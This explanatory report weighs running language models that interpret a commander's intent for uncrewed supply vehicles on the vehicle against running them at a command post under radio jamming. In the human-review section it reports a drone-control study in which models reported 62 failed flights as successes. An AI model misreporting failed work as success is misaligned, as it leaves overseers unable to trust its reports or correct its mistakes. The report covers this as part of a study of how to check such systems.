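# Interpreting a Commander's Intent Under Jamming: Language Models on the Vehicle or at the Command Post

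## Commander's intent and the two places a language model can read it

A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is for and what should be true when it ends. Armies include it in their orders so that subordinates can keep working toward the same result when the plan no longer fits the situation. Engineers have begun to use large language models to turn such orders into tasks for uncrewed vehicles, such as driverless trucks and small drones. These models are programs that learn to read and write ordinary prose from large amounts of text. The commander speaks or types an order, and the model writes out what each vehicle should do.

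A ground-station model runs at the command post, or on a server the command post can reach, and people there can check its interpretation of the order. But its output travels to the vehicle by radio, and jamming (deliberate transmission that drowns out the wanted signal) can cut that link for minutes or for the whole trip. An on-board model runs on the vehicle's own computer and needs no link, but it has to be small enough to fit there, and nobody checks its interpretation once the vehicle is out of contact.

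### What intent is for

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and the desired end state. It may also list key tasks that the force as a whole must complete. An intent statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Intent drives the choice of a course of action during planning, and during execution it sets the limits within which subordinates may act on their own initiative.

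Commander's intent is part of a wider approach called mission command. Under it, commanders tell subordinates what result they want and let them choose the method. The reasoning is that no plan covers every case and that the person on the spot often sees more than headquarters does. The idea goes back to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888. The U.S. Army tied it to slow communications as early as 1905, saying that "detailed instructions are to be avoided" where an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime.

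Most Western armies now say they use mission command but practise it quite differently, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command*, a study of how soldiers and robots might work together. Even the definition of intent varies. The Australian definition includes the commander's method, while the American one covers only purpose, key tasks and end state.

Intent matters most when a subordinate loses contact with the commander and the orders no longer fit, because the written intent is then the only guidance that still applies. While the radio works, a subordinate who doubts the plan can ask. The U.S. Army wants subordinates to do that when time permits, by reporting the new situation, recommending a course of action and letting the commander weigh the effect on everyone else. When they cannot reach the commander, initiative is "required, not just permitted":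 they must depart from orders that no longer fit, stay within the intent and report when they can.

The safeguard against misreading comes earlier, in the back-brief. *Operational Terms*, the U.S. Army's official glossary, defines it as a briefing in which subordinates review with the commander how they intend to accomplish their mission. Marines use a similar briefing, the confirmation brief. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a commander explains that the subordinate states their understanding of the intent, which exposes gaps and discrepancies between the two plans. The term "back-brief" can cover both, since in each the subordinate restates the order and the plan before acting, while a misreading is still easy to fix.

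A commander can even convey intent by letter. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman describing the work he wanted done, left Sherman free to choose the method, and asked to see a plan as early as possible. Sherman wrote back six days later, setting out his plan and restating Grant's aim in his own words.

### An order for a blood delivery

Suppose an aid post needs blood. A driverless ground vehicle carries it, and a small drone flies ahead to look at the road. The order is to arrive before dark, avoid the ridge road if possible, and not reveal the post. The U.S. Army is already buying vehicles for this sort of work. In August, John (2026) reported in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* that it had picked six vendors to supply prototype resupply vehicles that can also evacuate casualties.

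The order is under-specified, meaning it states a goal and leaves some steps or limits to inference. "Before dark" could mean before sunset or before the end of usable twilight, which at middle latitudes comes about an hour later. "If possible" means the vehicle should avoid the ridge road but may use it if the alternative is bad enough, without defining how bad. "Do not reveal the post" names no action, but a sensible driver would infer that the drone should not circle over the post and that the vehicle should not sit outside it in the open.

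Between the commander's voice and the turning of a wheel there are several links, and few of them call for a language model.

| Link | What happens in the example | Language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Speech becomes text | No, speech-recognition software is enough; a typed order skips this link |
| Interpretation | The text, a map and the vehicle's data become tasks, limits and priorities | Yes |
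| Structured plan | A file lists the route, the latest arrival time, the roads to avoid and the areas closed to the drone | No, this is the output of interpretation |
| Back-brief | The commander hears the plan in plain words and corrects it | Helpful, though a fixed template can do a plainer version |
| Plan validator | Conventional software rejects a plan that breaks fixed rules or cannot work | No |
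| Vehicle controller | Software steers, brakes and follows the route | No |

Interpreting the commander's intent is the only step that needs a language model, assuming the commander keeps using ordinary language. It is also the hardest step to check automatically. A plan validator can confirm that the route exists on the map, that the battery will last and that the arrival time falls before the limit, but it can't confirm that the plan is what the commander meant. For example, the model might turn "avoid the ridge road if possible" into a flat ban. The resulting plan would use the valley road, deliver the blood on time and pass every check. The mistake would do harm only if the valley road closed, because the ban would then rule out the ridge road as an alternative.

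### Before departure and after

The first interpretation happens before the vehicle leaves, while it is parked near the people who wrote the order or at least in contact with them. Jamming has little effect at this stage. There is time to run a large model, the commander can hear a back-brief, and somebody can ask what "dark" means.

Re-interpretation means working out again what the same order requires after circumstances change. In the example, the vehicle loses contact with the command post partway along the valley. Soon afterwards the drone, still within short range of the vehicle, sends back a picture showing that the valley bridge is down.

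The plan has failed, but the order still applies. Ordinary route-planning software will propose the ridge road almost at once, but it is harder to decide whether the order now allows that route. The answer depends on why the commander wanted to avoid the ridge, and the order doesn't include the reason. If the surface is rough and might damage the cargo, driving slowly could be enough. If the ridge is in plain view, a vehicle on it could lead observers to the aid post, and the instruction not to reveal the post had no "if possible" attached. The vehicle could instead take a long detour and arrive after dark, wait at the bridge, or return with the blood still on board. The U.S. Army tells commanders to give the purpose of each key task so that subordinates can settle questions like this one, and half a sentence explaining why to avoid the ridge would probably have been enough here.

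The staff might also have foreseen the broken bridge and planned a "branch", the U.S. Army's term for a contingency option built into the base plan. Conventional software could then switch to the ridge road without a language model. Good planning therefore reduces the need for re-interpretation, perhaps by a lot, because a blocked road is among the most predictable problems. But planners can't list every combination of problems in advance, such as a broken bridge, a drone low on battery, and light fading faster than forecast.

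A ground-station model can reinterpret the order only if news of the bridge reaches the command post and a revised plan reaches the vehicle. In an outage, a period when the vehicle and command post cannot exchange usable messages, neither gets through. The vehicle then follows its lost-link behaviour, which is whatever people set it to do in that case, such as hold, return or continue. An on-board model could reinterpret the order during the outage.

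If the commander learns during an outage that the aid post has moved, an on-board model still will not receive the message. It can use only the vehicle's sensors and stored data. The U.S. Army expects subordinates to weigh the risk of falling out of step with the rest of the operation before they depart from orders, but in an outage the vehicle's information about the rest of the operation is as old as the last message.

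Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposed giving drones a version of commander's intent because jamming cuts them off from their operators. Corbett argued that today's more autonomous systems follow a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks when the mission changes. Corbett would load the intent before launch, mainly as key tasks, because discrete, well-defined tasks are the easiest to convert into machine inputs. In Corbett's reconnaissance scenario, the drones fall back on those tasks when the link drops, and a drone with something to report flies back toward its operator until the link returns.

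This works well in an outage if the tasks still make sense. But it is mostly a first interpretation stored for later use, and it would not get the blood past the bridge. Corbett thought software could already extract tasks from written intent, but found little research on doing so in a military setting.

Under mission command, armies have long told subordinates to act on intent when contact fails. This supports the on-board model less than it may seem to, because the U.S. Army extends that freedom to people whose competence a commander has judged. It expects tighter or looser control depending on training, trust and how ambiguous the legal and ethical questions are. The commander remains responsible for whatever the subordinate does.

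Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to delegate authority to machines within the bounds of intent, partly because an adversary can disrupt the links that constant control depends on. But they reproduce an assessment in which competence and risk acceptance carry over to machines, mutual trust does not, and intent, orders and initiative are each rated "Yes and No". On initiative, they worry that a more complex environment raises the chance of misinterpretation and of action beyond what the commander would accept. The broken bridge is a fairly mild case of this because it involves one road, one cargo and three short clauses, though a careful human could still get it wrong.

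### Why size comes into it

Engineers use several machine learning terms when they compare the two locations. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count, usually in the billions, is the standard measure of a model's size. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a model takes in and puts out. A model normally generates its answer one token at a time, so tokens per second is a measure of its speed.

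Distillation means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, in the hope that a model small enough for a vehicle will keep much of the larger one's skill with orders. Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Going from sixteen bits per parameter to four cuts storage to roughly a quarter, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

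### What the Pentagon asked for

In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, made the clearest public statement of demand for this technology. With the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, it launched a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software to translate a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic [touch] input into machine execution" (DIU, 2026). The software had to work with vehicles of any make and coordinate them as a fleet. Vendors would go through increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they failed one. Some AI companies took part only within limits they set themselves.

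Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the Warfare Group, wanted people to give commands in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities." The blood delivery example includes all four in one sentence.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes DIU's detailed guidance to bidders and gives sample commands. One is a conditional order that tells a craft to hold position, save its battery and await further tasking unless a threat crosses a named line. DIU required the Orchestrator to "function effectively under intermittent connectivity." It added that the software "may also eventually need to be run in a disconnected, edge environment" without the cloud, meaning without distant data centres.

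Coping with an intermittent link was a requirement from the start ("must"), while running with no cloud at all was a prospect ("may also eventually"). The word "edge" doesn't settle where the model should sit. In computing it means near the place of use, which could be a server in a tent at the command post or a computer bolted into the vehicle. A vendor could satisfy that wording with a ground-station model that loses contact with its vehicles whenever someone jams the radio.

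DIU also required realistic displays of communications availability and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control." Without such a display, the command post's screen in the blood delivery example might keep showing the vehicle moving up the valley after contact failed, based only on the old plan. The operator would believe the vehicle could still receive an order to stop, when it could not and might already be on the ridge.

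This is hard to reconcile with Donovan's demand, in the DIU announcement, that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why." During an outage, nobody at the command post can know what the vehicle is doing. A display can accurately show only the vehicle's last confirmed state and what people had authorised it to do from there.

Testing in the challenge was supposed to begin within ten days of selection, with further stages over about six months. On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced that it had "advanced" the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department restated the programme's aims but gave no measurements. It will publish results when the challenge is complete, so it has not yet released figures on how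 often any entrant's software read an order correctly, with or without a working link.

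## What a jammed link can still carry

In the blood delivery example so far, the radio link has either worked or failed. Jamming often leaves a link partly working, so that live video freezes but short text messages still arrive slowly. This affects where the model should sit, because an order takes far less data to send than the picture someone might need to reinterpret it.

### Why video fails first

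A receiver has to pick the wanted signal out of everything else that reaches its antenna. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out the highest rate at which a link can carry data almost free of errors:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz (the width of the radio band in use), S is the received power of the wanted signal, and N is the noise power in that band. Jamming that resembles random noise, the usual textbook case, adds to N.

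A channel 10 MHz wide has a capacity of 10 Mbit/s when noise and jamming together are as strong as the signal. The capacity drops to about 1.4 Mbit/s when they are ten times as strong as the signal, and to about 140 kbit/s when they are a hundred times as strong. Even at ten thousand times the signal's strength, the formula gives about 1.4 kbit/s, which is too slow for video but enough for text.

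Radios get near these low rates with spread-spectrum transmission. The transmitter spreads a slow message over a much wider band than the message needs, following a pattern that the receiver also has. The receiver reverses the pattern, which returns the message to its original band and leaves the jamming spread out. The resulting advantage, called processing gain, is the bandwidth divided by the data rate. Engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means a factor of ten and 20 dB a factor of a hundred.

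In the same 10 MHz band, video at 2 Mbit/s has a processing gain of 5, or about 7 dB, and text at 1 kbit/s has a gain of 10,000, or 40 dB. Suppose the receiver needs the message to be ten times stronger than the noise after this step, which is a fairly typical figure. The video then gets through only if its signal arrives about twice as strong as the jamming, while the text gets through even when the jamming is a thousand times stronger than the signal. In open space, where power falls with the square of distance, a jammer would have to be about 45 times closer to the receiver to block the text than to block the video. Signals fade faster near the ground, so the ratio is smaller for a truck in a valley.

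A radio gets this benefit only if it has a slow mode to fall back on. One that can send only 2 Mbit/s video will lose the picture. Even with a slow mode, processing gain helps little once a strong enough jammer overloads the receiver's electronics.

Reports from Ukraine roughly match the textbook account. The Australian Army Research Centre describes radio jamming there as continuous, "though there is always some available spectrum." According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, the links that carry steering commands to small drones have worked well enough to keep the drones in use, while video remains an acute weakness. That is partly because the other side can watch the video too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data rate.

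### Sending a photograph at 1 kbit/s

A byte is eight bits, so a 2 kB order contains about 16,000 bits and takes 16 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s.

| Message | Size | At 1 kbit/s | At 2 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written order of about 300 words | 2 kB | 16 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Description of a map in text | 20 kB | 160 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Photograph | 200 kB | About 27 minutes | 0.8 seconds |

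Real links take longer, because some of the bits go on addressing and error correction and the radio has to repeat whatever arrives damaged.

A jammed link may therefore carry an order to the vehicle but not carry back the image the command post needs to re-interpret that order. In the blood delivery, the command post could send "take the ridge road, slowly" in under a second. But it would have no reason to do so unless it knew about the bridge, and the evidence is a photograph stored on the vehicle.

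The vehicle can send a heavily compressed version of the photograph, which might be 20 kB and take under three minutes. A short message such as "valley bridge down", with a position, takes less than a second, and ordinary image-recognition software could probably produce it. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has recommended this general approach for air manoeuvre forces, combining satellite links and relays with software that minimises the data they need to pass.

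Short reports considerably weaken the case for an on-board language model, since they let a commander and a ground-station model work on the problem over a very poor link. However, the command post receives only what the vehicle's software selected. "Valley bridge down" leaves out any shallow crossing fifty metres upstream and the people standing on the ridge. The commander can ask about those things in a short message, but the vehicle needs software that can answer.

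Long transmissions also risk giving away the sender's position. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a RUSI paper based on visits to Ukrainian units, reports that radio emissions are the most reliable passive means of tracking enemy positions. A vehicle that spends 27 minutes uploading a photograph from beside the aid post could break the instruction not to reveal the post.

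Jamming acts on receivers, so the two directions of a link can fail separately. A jammer close to the vehicle may block incoming orders while the vehicle's reports still reach a command post many kilometres back. The commander then knows what has gone wrong but can't get new orders through, so only an on-board model or a stored plan can help.

### Outages in Ukraine

Few figures have been published on how long jamming outages last. Most come from single units and single events, and they measure different things.

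The most detailed count comes from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), which gives statistics that Jajcay kept on one drone team over six months in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The team flew small attack drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of its flights. About 3% more failed because nobody had warned the team that Ukrainian jammers would be on, and at least 3% because of interference from other drones.

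The 31% is a share of flights lost, not of time without a link. These drones crash if they lose contact at the wrong moment, so an outage of a few seconds can count as much as one of an hour. The figure also excludes missions the team refused because it expected jamming, and includes some that commanders insisted on when jamming was almost certain. Counting refused missions lowers the team's success rate from 43% to between 20% and 30%, which implies that the team refused between about 30% and just over half of all requests because of bad weather, faulty equipment or jamming.

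The radios were also cheap and analogue, with few of the protections described above. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes a later shift to digital video links that hop between frequencies. Drone makers have also spread their links over a wider range of frequencies, and jammers along the front do not cover all of it. So 31% is probably too high for a well-equipped supply vehicle in late 2026, but it is not a safe upper limit because the jammers have changed too.

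Jajcay reports that announced jamming by the Ukrainian side sometimes kept the team on the ground for several hours. Infantry and vehicle crews with small portable jammers used them much more briefly, switching them on when they heard a drone. According to Watling, heavy jamming tends to come in bouts because it degrades the jamming side's own drones and communications. Units therefore have to coordinate it with their other activities, and they use it most aggressively just before and during an assault.

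The outage with the clearest start and end was caused by a software failure at Starlink, not jamming. Hunder (2025), in *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*, reported that the satellite internet service went down along the entire front for about two and a half hours one night in July 2025. Ukrainian forces rely on Starlink partly because it has resisted jamming so well. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company's system collects video from thousands of drone crews, called depending on cloud services for command a "huge risk".

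If every vehicle reaches its ground-station model through the same satellite service, one fault can cut them all off at once. The commander then can't send another vehicle instead, as would be possible if a local jammer had affected only the vehicles in one valley.

War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes the closest match to the blood delivery, a casualty evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026. A ground robot travelled about 12 km each way over 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier. A drone hit it and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. A short outage matters little on a trip that slow. Successes like this are also more likely to be reported than trips on which the robot permanently loses its link halfway there.

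Links to ground vehicles must work much of the time. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine writing for the Modern War Institute, reports that ground robots carry out 80% of supply runs in one Ukrainian brigade and 90% in the contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that operators still drive most such vehicles remotely, so most of those runs needed a usable link for much of the way. One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that in some conditions the robots fail to arrive four times out of five, but blamed enemy drones and rough ground.

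In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, calls stable communications the critical constraint on ground robots. According to the article, a robot that briefly loses its connection does not simply pause "gracefully". That problem, at least, can be fixed without a language model, by changing what the robot does when it loses the link.

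### Losing satellite navigation

A vehicle can lose its position fix while its data link still works, and the reverse, because satellite navigation systems such as GPS use separate signals on separate frequencies. The vehicle only receives these signals, which are unrelated to satellite internet services like Starlink. The basic civilian GPS signal has a processing gain of about 43 dB, slightly more than the text link above has. But the satellites are about 20,000 km away, and their signal is so faint when it reaches the ground that a small jammer can still drown it out.

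According to Watling, armies jam navigation to disrupt precision strikes, and jam control and communication channels to protect troops on the move. Jajcay's team flew drones without GPS receivers to keep costs down, and GPS jamming was so widespread that a receiver would often have been useless anyway. The pilots found their way by watching the video and listening to a navigator.

An on-board language model does not solve this problem. A vehicle without satellite navigation has to estimate its position from cameras, motion sensors and wheel rotation, and small errors build up with distance. If the estimate is off by 400 metres, the model may interpret the order correctly and still pick the wrong turning. A ground-station model using the same estimate can make the same mistake, although a person watching the vehicle's video might recognise a landmark and correct the position.

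### Relays, mesh radio and fibre

If the command post can stay in contact, the vehicle may not need to interpret anything alone. Units in Ukraine combine several methods to make contact more likely. Rivero lists satellite links, direct radio, fibre-optic cable and airborne relays.

A relay is a radio placed between two others to pass messages along. It shortens the distance each signal travels, and halving that distance roughly quadruples the received power in open space, a gain of 6 dB. A relay in the air can also keep a line of sight over hills and buildings, which matters more for a ground vehicle. Many links fail without any jamming. When Rivero drove bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan in 2013, the team's missions failed most often because buildings and ditches blocked the line of sight.

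Relay drones have kept Ukrainian units in contact when jamming disrupted their ground radios, according to Molloy. But batteries, weather and gunfire limit how long a relay drone can stay in the air, and its own receiver can also be jammed. In the blood delivery, the small drone could climb and act as a relay, but then it could not scout the road ahead. Near the end of the trip, it would also be hovering close to the post that everyone is under orders not to reveal.

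In a mesh network, every radio can forward messages for the others, so traffic can take another path if a radio drops out. In *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field*, Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025) used a mesh network to connect wheeled robots to GPT-4o, a large model running on OpenAI's servers. Cellular or satellite internet linked the mesh to those servers, and the team placed extra radios around the site by hand to extend the mesh's range.

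The robots completed 12 of 14 missions. Both failures came on the longest task, which averaged 1,200 metres, and were caused by communication loss and drift in the robot's estimate of its position, without any jamming. The team said robots will eventually leave radio range and should be able to keep operating and find their way back. A mesh also takes time to set up, and someone has to carry the radios to useful places, which is hard along a valley that people want to keep out of.

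Fibre-optic cable doesn't use the radio spectrum, so jammers can't affect the signal. The vehicle unspools a hair-thin glass fibre as it goes, and the photograph that took 27 minutes would arrive in well under a second. The range is enough for many supply runs. Molloy puts the typical range of fibre-controlled drones at 15 to 25 km in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50 km.

Fibre has physical drawbacks. The spool is heavy and bulky, the fibre snags on vegetation, and blast or rough ground can cut it. Jajcay notes that drones on fibre cannot easily double back or circle, and that a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio version. At the broken bridge, the blood vehicle might have to drive back over its own cable to reach the ridge road. One of Molloy's interviewees described areas around Pokrovsk so covered in discarded fibre that it wrapped around vehicles'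 running gear and stopped them after about 100 metres.

Satellite internet gets around hills and much local jamming, but Rivero reports that terminals often deliver as little as 10 Mbit/s, and that the poor video makes the robots less effective. That rate would be ample for orders, maps and still photographs, so a ground-station model could work well over a satellite link too slow to give a remote driver good video. The Lowy Institute judges that satellite links aren't enough by themselves and that crews still need backup radios and airborne relays. All these methods make outages rarer or shorter, but someone must still decide what the vehicle does during one.

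### Neglect tolerance and the length of an outage

Whether an outage does any harm depends on how long the vehicle can keep performing acceptably without a person's attention, which researchers in human-robot interaction call neglect tolerance. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University developed the idea in the early 2000s, partly to work out how many robots one person could supervise. If each robot runs well for nine minutes after a minute of attention, one operator can in principle supervise ten.

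Neglect tolerance depends on the task and surroundings as well as the robot, and it can change abruptly. On an open valley road with a stored route, the vehicle carrying blood might need no attention for an hour. Once the bridge is down, how long it can wait depends on how much daylight is left.

Suppose the vehicle reaches the broken bridge at 16:00, the commander has defined "dark" as 17:30, and the trip by the ridge road takes 40 minutes. The vehicle can wait 50 minutes and still arrive on time. If the link comes back by then, the commander can decide about the ridge, and waiting adds only the risk of sitting near a bridge. A brief loss of the kind reported near Pokrovsk would probably be harmless here, but an outage of two and a half hours would last too long for the commander to decide in time.

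If jamming still lets 1 kbit/s through, the full photograph would arrive at about 16:27. That is slow but workable, because it leaves 23 minutes for the model and the commander to work out an answer and send it back. A short text report would leave nearly all of the 50 minutes. On these numbers, an on-board model is worth having only when the outage is close to total and lasts longer than the slack in the schedule. With only five minutes of slack, it could help in far more outages.

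An on-board model can lengthen neglect tolerance by getting the vehicle moving again, but only if it interprets the order correctly. Wrongly taking the ridge road may be worse than waiting, because revealing the aid post would endanger everyone in it, not just the one patient harmed by a late delivery.

In the original research, the operator could usually return to a neglected robot at will. During an outage the operator can't, and nobody can tell the vehicle whether contact will return in five minutes or three hours. Ordinary route-planning software can still calculate that the vehicle has to leave by 16:50. If the vehicle waits until then, the decision stays with the commander for as long as the deadline allows.

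## What human review at the command post catches, and what is lost without it

If the vehicle waits at the broken bridge until 16:50, the commander can make the decision. The delay is worthwhile only if the commander would catch a mistake that the vehicle would have acted on by itself. People easily catch some kinds of misreading, but in experiments they have also approved many bad plans. An outage also takes away other things, such as news that the order has changed, and these may matter more than the commander's review.

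### From order to approved plan

Reviewing a model's plan is a back-brief with the model in the subordinate's place. For the blood delivery it would go roughly like this:

1. The model turns the order into a structured plan, with a version in plain words that starts by restating the order. It might read: "Deliver the blood to the aid post by 17:30. Take the valley road. Do not use the ridge road. The drone scouts ahead and stays 500 metres from the post."
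2. Below that, the model lists what it had to assume, for instance that "dark" means 17:30 and that the ban on the ridge road has no exceptions.
3. The commander, or a staff officer who knows what the commander wants, approves the plan or corrects it in ordinary language. After a correction, the model revises the plan and shows it again.
4. The command post sends the approved plan, and the vehicle confirms which version it holds.

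The list of assumptions probably helps the most. A flat ban on the ridge road would pass every automatic check, but a commander who remembers saying "if possible" has a fair chance of objecting to "no exceptions".

The plain-words version should come from the structured plan, not the order. Otherwise the model could restate the order perfectly and send the vehicle a different plan. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a test of language models that fly drones through software commands, the models reported 62 failed flights as successes. In 23 of them, the model had received a true message that was easy to misread, most often the word "success" when the drone had accepted a movement command but had not yet moved. If a model can misreport a finished flight, its account of a planned trip needs an independent basis too.

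*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a planning system for drone searches that uses much the same procedure. Nothing flies until the operator confirms the proposed mission. The operator can reject it for reasons the model could not have known, such as a sudden gust of wind, and the system then treats the correction as a high-priority constraint. The paper credits the confirmation step with "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution", which would be true only if operators noticed every error and every error were visible in the plan.

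| Error | In the blood delivery | Can a back-brief expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | The plan heads for last week's aid post | Yes, most easily on a map |
| Ignored limit | Nothing stops the drone from circling over the post | Yes, but the reviewer has to notice something missing |
| Invented assumption | The model treats the ridge road as closed | Yes, if the plan states the assumption |
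| Fact that only the reviewer knows | Engineers will close the valley road at 16:00 | Yes |
| Fact that nobody knows yet | The valley bridge is already down | No |
| Faulty execution | The plan includes a ten-minute wait, and the vehicle waits four | No |

The last row shows a problem that more careful review would not fix. In *Agentic Harness*, models were asked to hold a drone in place for about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that, and 53 ended before eight seconds had passed. A reviewer who read "hold for ten seconds" would have been right to approve it. Leaving the timing to conventional software would fix the problem.

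A back-brief before departure could not have caught the broken bridge either. Catching it requires a second back-brief after the drone's picture arrives. An on-board model can give the first back-brief as well as a ground-station model can, but the outage prevents the second.

Reviews of simple plans take a few minutes. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) reports a pilot in which people used ordinary language to set goals for robots that take apart electric-car batteries, then approved an ordered list of tasks. Getting from goal to action took 198 seconds on average, compared with roughly 300 seconds for planning by hand. A second model and a conventional filter had already removed format and consistency errors, so the person had little to do except approve the list. The participants approved all 14 lists before the robots acted, so the pilot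 doesn't show whether they would have stopped a bad one.

Correcting a plan adds time. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people who corrected a robot's plan for a cleaning job needed 2.4 rounds on average, though all of them ended with a plan that worked. With a ground-station model, those rounds happen at the command post and only the final plan crosses the radio link. An on-board model would have to send every draft, but a 2 kB plan takes 16 seconds to send at 1 kbit/s, so transmitting three drafts would take less than a minute. A badly jammed link can therefore still support a review if it carries messages both ways.

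### How well people check machine-made plans

One experiment put people in a position fairly close to the commander's. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked participants to play the operator of several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked outside information that the participants had, such as the commander's intent. Participants chose better when the display showed more of the agent's reasoning and the outcomes it predicted, and they took no longer to decide. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a review of U.S. Army research, reports that the fuller displays reduced both the acceptance of bad recommendations and the rejection of good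 ones.

But the setup favoured the reviewers. They had two plans to compare, they knew the missing fact, and the agent was wrong often enough to keep them alert. Reviewers would have far less reason to check carefully if a model misread only one order in fifty.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people a harder task. Participants read sets of rules for a robot team's movements in a simple game of capture the flag and judged whether every plan that followed the rules would win. They could answer yes, or answer no and say whether the rules were impossible to satisfy or the team could still lose. They were right 45% of the time. Half the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved every one would have scored about 50%.

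That comparison is slightly unfair, because a person who rejected a bad rule set for the wrong reason also scored zero. But the participants clearly leaned toward approval. They were usually right about valid rules, but wrong more often than right about rules that allowed a loss. Translating the symbols into English didn't improve their scores, although they preferred the English version. People familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

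Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found one way to win. The same habit would be dangerous in the blood delivery, because a reviewer could see a good route up the valley and never check what the plan allows if the valley road closes.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used everyday tasks instead. The study analysed answers from 248 people recruited online. They saw plans that GPT-3.5-turbo (now a very old model) had written for jobs such as booking flights and paying off a credit card, and said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Three of the six plans had flaws, but participants mostly trusted both the flawed and the sound ones. Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 27% distrusted a flawed plan, while 75% to 97% trusted a sound one.

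The lowest figures exaggerate the problem a little, since one of the flawed plans still led to the right result 78% of the time when the software ran it without human involvement. The currency task is a clearer test because its unedited plan failed every time. The plan put two exchanges into a single step, and the software carried out only one of them. Among the people who could not edit the plan, 11% in one group and 20% in the other distrusted it. Combining the exchanges broke a format rule, so a plan validator could have caught the error.

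The way a plan is laid out can help reviewers. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 20 people with technical backgrounds answered questions about robot task specifications. They got 65.0% right when the specification was in its standard logical form and 86.3% when it was in a hierarchical form, which they also answered faster. Both figures are inflated because the analysis left out respondents who did badly. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's explanations helped people judge its plans more accurately but hardly changed how much they trusted the planner.

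Too much explanation can make people perform worse. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, covers five experiments like Mercado's. Showing the agent's reasoning generally helped, but in two of the five, adding further information hurt performance. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar result from simulated convoys, where an agent suggested route changes after unexpected events, much as a model would at the bridge. Short explanations made people less likely to accept bad suggestions, but unnecessary detail hurt their performance.

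Approving a wrong plan because software produced it is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A review screen with a large "approve" button and a long form for changes would encourage the same behaviour.

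A commander should do better than most of these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that did not find bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions found much less of it. Unlike the people who checked plans for Siu and He, the commander also wrote the order and can compare the plan with its remembered purpose. A tired night-shift staff officer checking a plan against someone else's order is closer to the people in the experiments.

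### The Pennsylvania trials

The field trials by Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania show how a large model on a server performs when the link mostly works. Their planner, SPINE, takes an order in ordinary language and a partial map, infers the missing steps and writes a sequence of tasks. Conventional software checks each sequence before the robot acts on it. If a task breaks a rule, the software sends the reason back to the model, which writes a new sequence.

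Wheeled robots running SPINE with GPT-4o on a remote server completed 12 of 14 missions in urban, semi-urban and rural areas. The missions required two to eight reasoning steps. Communication loss and position drift caused the two failures. The plans went to the robots after automatic checks, without a person approving each one, so the result supports using a server-based model more than it supports human review.

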